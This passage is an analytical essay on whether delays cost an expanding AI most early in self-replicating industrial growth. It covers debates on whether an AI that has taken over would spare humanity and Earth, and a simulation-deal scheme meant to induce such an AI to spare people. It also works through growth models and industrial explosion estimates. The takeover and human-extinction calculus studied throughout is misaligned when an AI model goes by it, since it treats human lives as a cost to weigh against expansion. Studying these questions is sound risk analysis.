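# Does a short delay cost an expanding AI most at the very start of its industrial growth?

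## Why would an expanding AI care about a short delay?

A self-replicating industry is a set of machines that can turn raw material and energy into more machines like themselves. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) traces the idea back to the 1940s. Most of the engineering work on it has concerned space, where a small factory sent to the Moon could build copies of itself, so most of the equipment would not have to be launched from Earth. NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education worked on a design in the summer of 1980, and the results appeared in Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Its chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposes a lunar factory whose copies could make further copies. Freitas (1981) had this factory grow from a 100-ton "seed", a term still used for the first set of machines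 able to make more machines like themselves.

Such an industry grows by doubling. According to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024), the NASA factory could build a copy of itself in a year, so one factory would become two after one year, four after two and eight after three. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double its productive capacity, is therefore one year. Ten doublings turn one unit into 1,024, twenty into just over a million, and thirty into about 1.07 billion. A seed of 100 tonnes would thus grow to about 107 billion tonnes in thirty years if nothing limited its growth.

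This is also why engineers find the idea attractive. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, assumes that putting a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, so a one-tonne seed costs $2 billion. By his figures, the seed makes a thousand copies in fewer than seven generations, which lowers the launch cost to $2,000 per kilogram of factory. After a million copies, which take fewer than thirteen generations, the launch cost is $2 per kilogram.

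The industry eventually reaches maturity, the point at which it hits the limit of its available energy and matter and stops growing. The seed stage is the early period when the industry is still small compared with what already exists on Earth. After ten doublings, the NASA factory would weigh about 100,000 tonnes, roughly as much as one large aircraft carrier. The last of thirty doublings, by contrast, would add as much plant as the seed and the first twenty-nine doublings combined.

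A delay in the first year would idle very few machines, because hardly any exist yet. It can look ruinous because each machine in the seed has about a billion descendants thirty doublings later.

### Is Earth too small to bother with?

In this debate, an AI "cares" about something if its goals rank outcomes by it, whether or not it has feelings. The argument about delay grew out of an older one about size. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, took control of the world and was indifferent to people. Would it take Earth apart, or mine asteroids instead?

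Optimists reply that Earth is a tiny part of the resources available to an expanding AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) accepts this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, where he estimates that Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, less than one part in two billion. If the AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the whole Sun, leaving a hole for Earth would reduce the energy it collects by that fraction. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not give $77 to a particular stranger just because he has so much.

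Yudkowsky's point is narrower than many of his readers thought. He grants that an AI that wanted people alive could easily keep them alive, since human bodies run on about 100 watts each and 800 gigawatts would cover everybody. But an AI with no use for a surviving Earth would have no reason to spare it, even though Earth is so small that sparing it would take few of the AI's resources.

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that the AI can use both the Sun and Earth, so long as the living matter on Earth yields more energy than it takes to collect. He also argues that extra energy early on might speed up the AI's thinking, its designs or its space probes. A faster start would let it reach more galaxies, because the reachable universe (the galaxies that a probe launched now could still reach) shrinks every year as space expands.

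In the comments under Soares's post, Paul Christiano agreed that an AI developing as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, though he thought the by-products of rapid industrialisation would do this well before any Dyson sphere did. But he estimated the extra resources an AI could get by killing everyone at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on many things they only faintly care about. Christiano argued that even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh so small a material gain.

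Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2025) reaches much the same view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Keeping people alive slows the industrial expansion a little, and he thinks this slowdown probably affects the AI's total resources more than anything else about sparing them. He and Christiano both guess that the slowdown would be weeks or months. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, thinks humans are unlikely to die as a side effect of industrial expansion because they would fight back, and he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, the AI's reasons for killing people would have more to do with winning a conflict than with saving time.

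### Matolcsi's proposal

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (September 2024) proposed a way to give an indifferent AI a reason to hold back. Matolcsi credits earlier versions of the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and a passage in the book *Superintelligence*, which calls it "anthropic capture".

His version starts from a future in which humanity has built a superintelligence that shares its aims, and has spread through a large part of the universe. Humanity then spends a small fraction of its wealth on simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to be good enough that an AI only just capable of taking over its world cannot tell them from reality.

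In some of these simulations an AI takes over, and the simulators watch how it behaves. It may prevent people from building a rival, but must otherwise leave them unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it and its successors will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation, and before it starts colonising space on a large scale. Trying to colonise space would itself test whether the world was simulated, because a simulator would struggle to fake so big a world. If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

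An AI that really has taken over Earth cannot rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Suppose it only wants as many planets as possible. Sparing humans loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is one of these simulations. It therefore does better by sparing them if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is above one in eleven. Matolcsi acknowledges that the figure of ten is made up, and says that the simulators could raise both the reward and the number of simulations.

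Readers raised several objections to the scheme. One argued that nobody alive today can bind the people of that distant future, who will be safe and may have better uses for ten planets. Another replied that the young AI could not be sure those people would refuse, and that a 50% chance that the deal would be honored would be enough. A third pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own, in which young AIs do well by ignoring humans. Soares doubted that the surviving branches of humanity would have enough resources for the trade. He calculated that if success had required winning 75 independent coin tosses, the survivors could give up everything they owned and still not secure a single star for the losers. He meant 75 as the threshold at which the trade fails, not as an estimate of humanity's odds. Matolcsi and others argued that the true odds could hardly be that bad.

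Besides these objections about whether the reward is credible, Matolcsi himself raised one about what an AI would lose by sparing Earth. He wrote that the real loss might be the delay, not the planet. An AI with no regard for human life might do best to turn the whole of Earth into its first industrial base and use it to produce probes, and the most efficient way of doing this would plausibly leave Earth uninhabitable. An AI that spares the inhabitants has to start more slowly. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. Three galaxies are worth vastly more than ten planets. Matolcsi adds that alien civilisations, if any exist, might claim further regions in the meantime.

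He answers that an AI might be in no hurry, because it would be wise to think hard before launching probes it cannot call back. If that thinking takes a long time, the AI can leave Earth alone and build its industrial base "on Mars or something". If the AI is in a hurry, he adds, three galaxies are still only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so the simulators could offer more.

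The second answer has a gap. Ord's figure is the loss from reaching the galaxies a year late, whereas the objection concerns an industry that starts a year late. Matolcsi treats the two as the same, and they may be. But if a month's delay among the first few machines set back everything after it by a decade, the loss would be over a hundred times larger than the one he uses. Closing the gap requires working out the final delay, meaning how much later maturity arrives because of some restraint along the way. Christiano's and Greenblatt's guesses do not settle this, because they concern the slowdown of the expansion as a whole and are not derived from a model of growth.

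The first question is whether an expanding AI loses more from a delay during the seed stage than from an equally long delay later. The second is whether a seed needs Earth's factories and living matter early on, or whether they are just handy. The second question hardly matters for a perfectly indifferent AI, which will take whatever is handy, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. It matters as soon as the AI has even a slight reason to leave Earth alone, such as a simulator's reward, a trade or a stray preference left over from training. The AI then has to weigh that reason against what it would lose by sparing Earth, and it could lose much more if it needs those resources than if they are just handy.

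### Three meanings of "delay"

The question is difficult partly because "delay" covers several kinds of restraint. Suppose an industry doubles every year and has reached 1,024 factories.

In a growth pause, existing factories keep producing but the industry builds no new ones. The 1,024 factories go on smelting metal, generating power and running computers for a year. At the end, there are still 1,024 factories, along with a year's worth of goods.

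A full stop is harsher: neither production nor growth takes place, and the AI has nothing to show for the year except the date.

A withheld resource is a fixed amount of plant, energy or matter that the industry may not use. The industry keeps growing without it. If 24 of the 1,024 factories are permanently off limits, the other 1,000 keep doubling and run about twelve days behind the original schedule.

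Matolcsi's scheme involves more than one of these. The AI has to put off large-scale expansion into space while it rewrites its code. This is a growth pause, or a full stop if the AI also suspends production. He says the AI should take as long as it needs, and he expects it to lose little by waiting, because any sensible AI would want to make sure of its successors' goals before building them. After that, it can grow as fast as it likes everywhere except on Earth, which is a withheld resource for a billion years.

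How much the AI must give up to spare people depends on what counts as sparing them. Greenblatt distinguishes between preserving Earth's environment, keeping humans alive in shelters while the oceans boil, and keeping them only as digital copies of their brains. According to him, the AI would give up the most in the first case and the least in the last.

### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody has built a self-replicating industry, so nobody has measured how a delay would affect one. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) reports that the "self-replicating" robots built up to then only assembled copies of themselves from prefabricated parts. The hard part is closure, the share of its own parts, by mass, that a system can make without outside supply. Metzger and colleagues (2016) explain in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* that nearly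 full closure is vastly easier than full closure, because making computer chips takes heavy, high-tech equipment. But a factory even slightly short of full closure needs ever larger shipments as it multiplies.

Newer work still consists of designs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes 20-tonne lunar factory modules, each drawing two megawatts from a nuclear reactor, and relies on asteroid material for full closure. More pessimistically, *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* allows that such factories may come only after people have settled the solar system by other means.

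The remaining evidence consists of growth models, engineering studies and estimates backed by argument. The models give exact results, but these depend on the assumptions used. The engineering studies give masses and build times for machines that have been designed but not built. Greenblatt calls the notes containing his estimates low-effort and the subject very speculative, and Christiano presents his figures as guesses.

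Even the doubling time is a calculated number. In an interview summarised in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Damon Binder gets roughly one year from input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, assuming that labour is free. This matches the NASA factory's one year, but Binder's figure describes a whole economy and NASA's describes a single plant on the Moon, so the agreement only weakly supports either.

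## Does a pause at the start cost more than the same pause later?

If an industry's growth depends only on its present size, a pause delays maturity by the same amount whenever it happens. A one-year pause makes maturity a year late whether the industry has four factories or a quarter of a billion. An early restraint can still cause a greater loss than a late one, but only for some kinds of restraint and some ways of measuring the loss.

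In symbols, the assumption is dK/dt = f(K), where K is the industry's productive capacity, dK/dt is the speed at which that capacity grows, and f is any rule that assigns a speed to each size. The rule doesn't depend on the date, so four factories add capacity as fast in year 2 as in year 200.

Exponential growth fits this description, with f(K) = rK and a constant doubling time. So does logistic growth, f(K) = rK(1 − K/K_max), which is almost exponential while the industry is small and slows as it nears its limit, K_max. Faster-than-exponential growth can also fit. If f(K) = rK², for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

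### Why every later date moves by the same amount

If a driver's route starts on slow town streets and ends on a motorway, an hour's stop makes her an hour late wherever she takes it. Her speed depends on where she is, and stopping doesn't change how fast she can drive on any stretch of road. Similarly, how fast an industry grows depends on its size, and a pause doesn't change how fast it can grow at any given size.

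The calculus is short. At size K, the industry needs a time dK/f(K) to add a small amount dK. The time it needs to grow from size a to size b is therefore the integral of dK/f(K) from a to b, which depends on the two sizes and nothing else. A pause of length d adds d to the total and leaves the integral alone. (A logistic industry gets ever closer to its limit without quite reaching it, so for that case maturity has to mean something like 99% of the limit.)

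Mathematicians call an equation of this kind autonomous. The result follows from a standard property of such equations, which is that shifting any solution along the time axis gives another solution. *Special Structure and Solutions of ODEs*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by Stephen Wiggins on ordinary differential equations (ODEs), proves this. Runestone Academy illustrates it with the equation y′ = y² − 1, where sliding one solution curve sideways produces other solutions.

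Suppose the industry pauses at time s and starts growing again at time s + d, from the size it had at time s. The original growth curve, shifted d later, has the same size at time s + d and follows the same growth rule. Under the usual conditions, by the theorem, only one solution can start from a given size at a given time, so the industry must follow the shifted curve from then on. Everything after the pause happens exactly d later than it would have without the pause, whenever the pause starts.

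A hypothetical industry starts with one unit of plant, doubles every year and stops growing at 2³⁰ units, about 1.07 billion. Without a pause, it reaches that cap at year 30. The table shows its size with no pause, with a one-year growth pause starting at year 2, and with the same pause starting at year 28.

| Year | No pause | Pause at year 2 | Pause at year 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
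| 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 28 | 268 million | 134 million | 268 million |
| 29 | 537 million | 268 million | 268 million |
| 30 | 1,074 million | 537 million | 537 million |
| 31 | 1,074 million | 1,074 million | 1,074 million |

The industry reaches the cap at year 31 whether it pauses early or late, and from year 29 onwards it is the same size in both cases.

The result assumes that the pause leaves the industry unchanged. If a twentieth of the plant wears out during the year and nobody replaces it, the industry has to regrow from 95% of its former size, which takes about another 27 days at one doubling a year. But this extra delay is also the same at every stage of exponential growth, because four factories take as long to regrow a lost twentieth as 268 million do.

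A more serious exception is growth whose speed depends on the date. LibreTexts shows that the time-shift property fails for dx/dt = λtx, under which an industry of a given size would grow faster at a later date.

### Early losses compound, but late losses are bigger

An early pause and a late pause of the same length leave the industry equally short of factories at year 30. The early pause looks worse because each machine in a seed has so many descendants, but it also prevents far fewer factories. It leaves the industry four factories short at year 3. Each of those would have become 2²⁷ factories by year 30, or about 134 million, so the industry ends up 537 million short. The late pause leaves the industry 268 million factories short at year 29. Each of those would have doubled only once by year 30, so the shortfall is again 537 million.

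As long as growth is exponential, the two effects cancel whenever the pause starts and however long it lasts. If a pause of length d starts at time s, the amount of plant left unbuilt is proportional to the amount that exists at that time, e^(rs). By some date T after the pause, each unbuilt unit would have multiplied by e^(r(T − s − d)). The product is e^(r(T − d)), so the loss at T doesn't depend on s.

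Doubling every year for thirty years means multiplying by two thirty times. A one-year pause replaces one of those twos with a one. The order of the factors doesn't change the product, so the pause halves the final total whenever it happens.

I suspect that savings advice is where many people get the contrary idea.

A pause in growth works like a year in which the bank pays no interest on a lump sum. If the account normally pays 7% a year, the final balance is about 6.5% lower, whichever year it was. Withholding a resource is closer to skipping a deposit, where timing does matter. At the same 7%, a saver who skips a $1,000 deposit at age 25 has about $15,000 less at 65, but only about $1,400 less if she skips it at 60.

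### What the industry fails to produce

An AI might care about more than the date of maturity. If it values what its industry makes, such as computation or energy, the loss from a pause is the output it misses over its whole future.

In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord does this kind of accounting for humanity. He plots humanity's value at each moment and treats the area under the curve as the total value of the future. He then estimates the value of bringing the whole curve forward by a short time δt. If the future ends on a fixed date, that value is roughly (final level − present level) × δt, because humanity skips a short period at today's level and gains one at the final level. For a delay, the sign is reversed. Ord fills the gap that a delay leaves with a flat line at the present level, which for an industry is a pause in growth.

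The industrial version takes only a few steps. Let each unit of plant produce one unit of output a year, and stop counting at some date long after maturity. Now divide the output of an industry that never pauses into three blocks:

- A is everything it makes before the moment when the pause would start.
- B is everything it makes from that moment until d years before the final date.
- C is what it makes in the last d years. The industry is mature by then, so C = K_max × d.

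Without a pause, the total is A + B + C. With a full stop, the industry makes A, makes nothing for d years, and then makes B, but reaches the final date before it can make C. A full stop at any stage therefore reduces the total by C, which equals K_max × d.

During a growth pause, the existing plant keeps running. If the industry has size K when the pause starts, it makes A before the pause, K × d during it, and B afterwards. Compared with the original total, it loses C and gains K × d, so the pause reduces total output by (K_max − K) × d.

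Ord's own formula is an approximation that works well when the curve changes slowly at both ends. He estimates that it is accurate to within 5% for a shift of up to a year if value changes by less than 5% a year. An industry that doubles every year changes much faster than that. But the formula for a growth pause is still exact, because output stays flat during the pause and the industry is on its plateau at the end.

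In the thirty-year example, a one-year pause would have these costs, as a share of one year's output at maturity:

| Pause starts at | Plant at that time | Cost of a full stop | Cost of a growth pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4 | 100% | 99.9999996% |
| Year 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 99.9999% |
| Year 20 | 1.05 million | 100% | 99.9% |
| Year 25 | 33.6 million | 100% | 96.9% |
| Year 28 | 268 million | 100% | 75% |
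| Year 29 | 537 million | 100% | 50% |
| Year 30 | 1,074 million | 100% | 0% |

So the claim about early delay is right in the sense that a growth pause sets an expanding AI back most during the seed stage and not at all at maturity. This is because existing plant keeps working during a growth pause and a seed has very little of it, not because growth compounds.

Waiting also helps very little for most of the industry's history. An AI that pauses growth in year 20 instead of year 2 reduces its loss by about a tenth of one percent. It has to wait until the last few doublings to reduce the loss much. Nearly the whole period of growth therefore counts as "early" in this sense, even the years after the industry has grown a millionfold.

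Cotton-Barratt (2015) found a similar pattern in a model of social movements. A young movement should choose between activities largely by how they affect its growth, while a fairly mature one usually does better to focus on its direct work. The same holds for an industry. A full stop loses K_max × d in total, of which (K_max − K) × d comes from lost growth and K × d from lost production. The loss therefore shifts from almost entirely growth in a seed to entirely production at maturity.

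In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt noted that larger movements spend more on communication and coordination, so doubling a movement's size might add much less than double the value. Large industries could have the same problem. If output rises only with the square root of the amount of plant, a growth pause at year 20 loses about 97% of a year's mature output instead of 99.9%, and one at year 28 loses 50% instead of 75%. An early pause still loses the most output, but the loss starts to fall from an earlier year.

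### Does the lost year ever come back?

All these loss estimates assume that the future ends on a fixed date. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) contrasts that case with one in which faster progress brings the end forward. The Sun burning out would be a fixed end, whereas a civilisation that develops sooner may also run out of resources sooner.

The effect of a pause depends on whether the industry runs on a flow of energy or a stock. Sunlight is a flow, so if the collectors are missing for a year, the industry permanently loses that year's light. A store of hydrogen fuel is a stock, and it will still be there next year. If the industry runs until the store is empty, a full stop postpones the same total output by a year. A growth pause doesn't change the total either, because whatever fuel the plant uses during the pause comes out of what it could have used later.

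K_max × d correctly measures the loss when a flow is lost, but overstates it when a stock is only delayed. The exception is a stock that shrinks during the delay, such as the reachable universe.

Even for a flow, the loss doesn't grow with the length of the future. Ord argues that when progress is advanced by a year, the gain is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, as long as the final level is the same. An industry that stops for a year loses about 0.1% of its total output if it then runs at full size for a thousand years, and about a billionth if it runs for a billion years.

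In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also measures delay by what a mature civilisation could have achieved. He argues that each year's delay in settling the universe is an enormous loss, because vast numbers of people could have been living happy lives in that year. Yet he concludes that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should put safety ahead of speed. By the arithmetic above, if a billion years of mature output are at stake, a one-year full stop is worth it if it raises the chance of ever reaching maturity by more than about one in a billion.

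### Withholding a fixed amount

Timing matters far more for a withheld resource. Suppose an industry would have size K but has to do without an amount R. It carries on with K − R. To reach the size it would have had, it needs n doublings, where

(K − R) × 2ⁿ = K, so n = log₂(K / (K − R)).

From then on the smaller industry follows the same growth curve as the larger one, n doubling times behind. If the industry doubles every year, going without half of its plant sets it back a year, a tenth about 55 days, and a billionth about 0.05 seconds. When the share R/K is small, the delay is about 1.44 × R/K doubling times.

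When the amount withheld is fixed, each doubling of the industry roughly halves the resulting delay. In the thirty-year example, two units are half the industry at year 2, so withholding them delays growth by a year. At year 12, the industry has 4,096 units, and withholding two delays growth by about six hours. At year 28, the delay is about a third of a second.

This is the strongest form of the claim that early restraint causes a large delay. The delay from the same two units falls by a factor of more than 90 million between year 2 and year 28, but a one-year pause causes a one-year delay at either date.

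An earlier restraint causes a longer delay because the amount it takes stays fixed while the industry grows. A one-time restraint that instead takes a tenth of existing plant sets the industry back about 55 days, whether it comes in year 2 or year 28. Similarly, in the savings example, skipping a $1,000 deposit matters more at 25 because the saver can't make up for it later with another $1,000.

A temporary restriction during the seed stage can delay the industry nearly as much as a permanent one, because giving the resource back later hardly helps. Suppose the industry loses the use of two of its four units at year 2 and gets them back at year 12, still only two because they sat idle. By then it has 2,048 units instead of 4,096. The two returned units bring maturity forward by only about half a day, so the industry still matures almost a year late.

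Permanent restrictions cause a further loss if they also lower the industry's final size. In Ord's framework, a fixed change in the level of value at every moment is worth the size of the change multiplied by the duration of the future, so this loss, unlike the loss from a delay, grows the longer the future lasts. If an industry has to leave a billionth of its final energy supply untouched for a billion years, it loses as much output as it would by stopping for one year at maturity. Over a thousand years, the same restriction would lose it only about half a minute of mature output.

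### Would kindness cost too much at the beginning?

The withheld-resource formula is relevant to an argument from an online debate about whether AIs would be even slightly kind to people. One participant argued that kindness would take the largest share of an AI's computing at the start, when humanity is largest relative to the AI, and concluded that the AI is therefore unlikely to be kind at all.

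The premise holds if people need a fixed amount. Suppose an AI has ten units of computing, permanently sets one aside for people, and doubles the other nine every year. The reserved unit is a tenth of its capacity at first, but only about one part in 9,000 after ten years. Nearly all of the damage happens at the beginning, and the final delay is again 55 days. If the AI could wait until year 10 to set the unit aside, the delay would be about an hour and a quarter.

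The AI might still agree. A tenth of its capacity on the first day is a very small share of what it will eventually have. Suppose the AI grows through thirty doublings and then runs at full size for a billion years. It loses about 0.15 billionths of its total output to the 55-day delay. It loses another 0.09 billionths by setting aside one unit, because one unit is about that share of its mature capacity. If the AI gave people's survival even a billionth of the weight it gave to everything else it could produce, it would accept a loss about four times as large as these two combined.

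The conclusion could still hold for an AI that budgets differently. Suppose it devotes a millionth of its current capacity to people at any given time. With ten units, it could give them only a hundred-thousandth of a unit. It couldn't spare a whole unit until it had a million, which would take nearly 17 years at one doubling a year, and people who need that unit to survive can't wait that long. So an AI with a very weak preference for human survival might save everyone or no one, depending on whether it compares the loss from saving them with its total future resources or with its current capacity. An impatient AI would also give an early loss more weight.

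The same participant expected people's needs to grow as they prospered, and thought having people around would make the AI's calculations harder at every level. Neither effect would be concentrated at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that together they always take up 1% of the AI's capacity. Its growth rate then falls by 1%, so each doubling takes about 3.7 days longer, and thirty doublings take 30.3 years instead of 30. Ord calls this kind of change a slow-down, because it stretches the whole trajectory instead of shifting it.

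Those 111 days are the smaller part of the loss. If the 1% continues after maturity, the AI loses 1% of its output for the rest of its future, which is about 40 million times as much as it lost in the fixed-need case. Most of that loss would come in the long period after growth had ended. It is therefore hard to argue that kindness both takes its largest share of output at the start and adds up to a large loss, because a fixed need, which does take its largest share at the start, adds up to little, and a need that keeps pace with the AI takes no larger a share at the start than later.

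Measuring humanity against the AI is also a problem. R in the formula is something the AI would otherwise have used to grow. People who feed themselves and run their own computers take up none of the AI's capacity, however many of them there are. By leaving them alone, the AI gives up whatever it could have taken from them and put to work.

Leaving existing industry alone could delay a seed by a lot. Suppose the industry is 1,023 times the seed's size, and the seed could have used all of it to make more machines like itself. By leaving it alone, the seed starts with 1/1,024 of what it might have had. That puts it ten doublings behind, or ten years at one doubling a year. If the seed could not have used the industry to copy itself, leaving it alone causes no delay.

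## What if growth speeds up over time?

If an industry's growth speed depends only on its size, a pause at any stage delays maturity by the full length of the pause. But machines may also get better at making machines, so an industry that doubles once a year at first might later double every week. The delay from an early pause then depends on why growth speeds up. If it speeds up because the industry has built more, a 30-day pause in the seed stage still makes maturity 30 days late. If it speeds up because of research that continues during the pause, the same pause might make maturity only 14 hours late.

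### From human workers to tiny machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how growth might speed up. Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote it, present it as a rough research note with uncertain methods. Their scenario starts with AI that can do people's thinking for them but has few robots.

At first, the AI directs human workers. It watches them through sensors such as phone cameras, advises each of them, and improves how whole factories are run. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors. Better individual work doubles output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. Better management triples it, which is roughly the lead top firms have over average firms. People who move from desk jobs to manual work double it again. The product is twelve, which they round to about ten. This gain comes only once, because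 there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Growth compounds from then on because the whole network of factories can build another like it. The factories make parts for machines that make other machines, so the network copies itself even though no single robot does.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. Davidson and Hadshar expect these machines to multiply fastest because small things are quicker to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than large animals, and a small object has more surface area for its weight for taking in material.

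Davidson and Hadshar estimate a first doubling time of about a year for the second stage. One of their two methods compares what factories produce in a year with what their equipment is worth. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints "billions", evidently a slip). If all that output had been new factories, the stock would have doubled in about two years. This leaves out wages, roughly half of the costs, but they think that running the plant day and night would more than make up for that. They also expect AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

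The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot pays for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and twice as productively does $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Doubling the number of robots requires new factories, and building them in weeks instead of a year or two would be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then roughly halve it because AI would do the design and management cheaply. They trust this method less than the other.

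The first doubling would take around a year according to the paper's main text, but "a few years, rather than months or decades" according to the end of its appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### How much faster could it get?

To estimate later doublings, Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it people have made. Across the whole economy, cumulative production has to double about three times before costs halve, compared with 1 to 2.5 times for hardware and 2 to 10 times for energy. They assume that robots that cost half as much to make will multiply twice as fast, and they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before costs fall that far.

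In the middle case, the doubling time shrinks steadily, halving every three doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, thirty doublings take just under five years, instead of thirty years at a constant pace. The first three doublings take about half of that shorter time.

Earth also has room for roughly thirty doublings. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion of them at 100 watts each, a billion times as many. By the end of that expansion, their curves give doubling times of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest. No factory will copy itself in under a second, so at least the fastest curve has to flatten well before the end.

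Animals give a less extreme comparison. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest doubling time for robots at days or weeks. They prefer flies and rats to bacteria as a guide because animals with brains may be capable of sophisticated behaviour, though they note that fruit flies may not be able to follow arbitrary instructions from an AI. Robots could double faster than these animals, because evolution need not have found the fastest possible replicator, or more slowly, because, unlike animals, they depend on heavy industry such as steelworks.

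### Binder's input-output estimates

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has put the one-year figure on a firmer footing. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the written series behind his interview with Forethought, he uses US government tables covering 398 industries. He assumes that machines do all the work and that nobody consumes anything. Every industry's output then goes to one of three uses: other industries use it up, it replaces worn-out equipment, or it becomes new equipment. In symbols,

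x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services an industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment it must own. The growth rate g that solves this equation with no negative outputs is the fastest steady rate at which the whole system can copy itself. Economists name this rate after John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

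In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years, if labour is free and factories run as they do now. Paying for robots at $30,000 each and for the computers that control them lowers the rate only to 0.56. Running factories round the clock raises it, while poorer ores, the replacement of fossil fuels and the wait for new buildings lower it. With all of these included, Binder estimates a doubling time of between nine months and 1.2 years, or about 20 months if people took half of the output.

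In an economy growing this fast, machinery makes up about 17% of output, against 1% of US output now. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long the shift from today's economy would take. Energy output would take about four years to double and roughly half as long to double again. Growth speeds up even without new technology, because an increasing share of factories and machines is the kind that makes other factories and machines.

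The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows any production method used at any time since 1947. Automated factories can do without offices and driver's cabs. They can also use cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last thirty years is a negligible part of the stock for most of its life. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

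At these speeds, construction time starts to matter more than the productivity of the machines. If new plant takes a time τ to come into use, and each unit of working plant produces a units of new plant per year, the growth rate g satisfies g = a·e^(−gτ). Suppose a is 10 and construction takes three months. The industry then doubles every 66 days. Without the wait, it would double every 25 days. Machines ten times as productive, with the same three-month wait, would shorten the doubling time only to 27 days.

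### A physical speed limit

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for the limit of what advanced engineering could achieve. He focuses on energy because a power system cannot reproduce itself in less time than it takes to generate the energy used to build it. In an all-electric economy, today's solar plants take about 1.6 years to generate that energy, longer than any other industry he lists.

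Most of a modern solar panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors. Binder designs a panel that only has to last a year. It is a thin plastic film that machines roll out and staple to the ground. With batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power line, the system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Once he includes the factories that make the system and the time it takes to build them, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days. For his other designs, it is between about nine and 23 days.

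Thermodynamics limits how far the payback time can fall. Making iron from ore takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the process, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum. If every material took only its minimum energy to make, the payback time would fall from ten days to about three. These limits apply only to energy supply, and Binder thinks robots and computer chips, which need much longer supply chains, could turn out to be slower.

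Simpler products can be copied much faster. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold up a large structure. Binder does not rule out that energy supplies could double within several days if nanotechnology could do all its work on site, without storage or power lines.

### Objections to the estimates

All of these figures assume that machines can do every job in the chain. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

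The economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason for caution: in their model of past growth, the slowest-improving tasks hold back total output, however fast the others improve. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. His reply addresses a shortage of workers, but a task that takes a fixed time, like the wait for a building in the formula above, would still slow growth however many workers were available.

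Computer chips may be such a case. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that the chip industry is so complex and has such long lead times that more money might not be enough to scale it up, and that chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder answered that chip plants are a small share of the capital needed, but said he hadn't looked into it in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide the problem. Another reader asked who would buy so many goods. That matters in a market economy, but an AI that wants machines for its own purposes doesn't need customers.

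A doubling time of around a year is therefore a reasonable starting point for an industry that can make everything it needs. The later figures, of days or weeks, are based on extrapolated curves, comparisons with animals, and unbuilt designs.

### If speed comes from experience

If an industry doubles every year for its first ten doublings and every week for the next twenty, then without a pause it matures after ten years and twenty weeks. Weekly doubling is at the fast end of these estimates; Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for it in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

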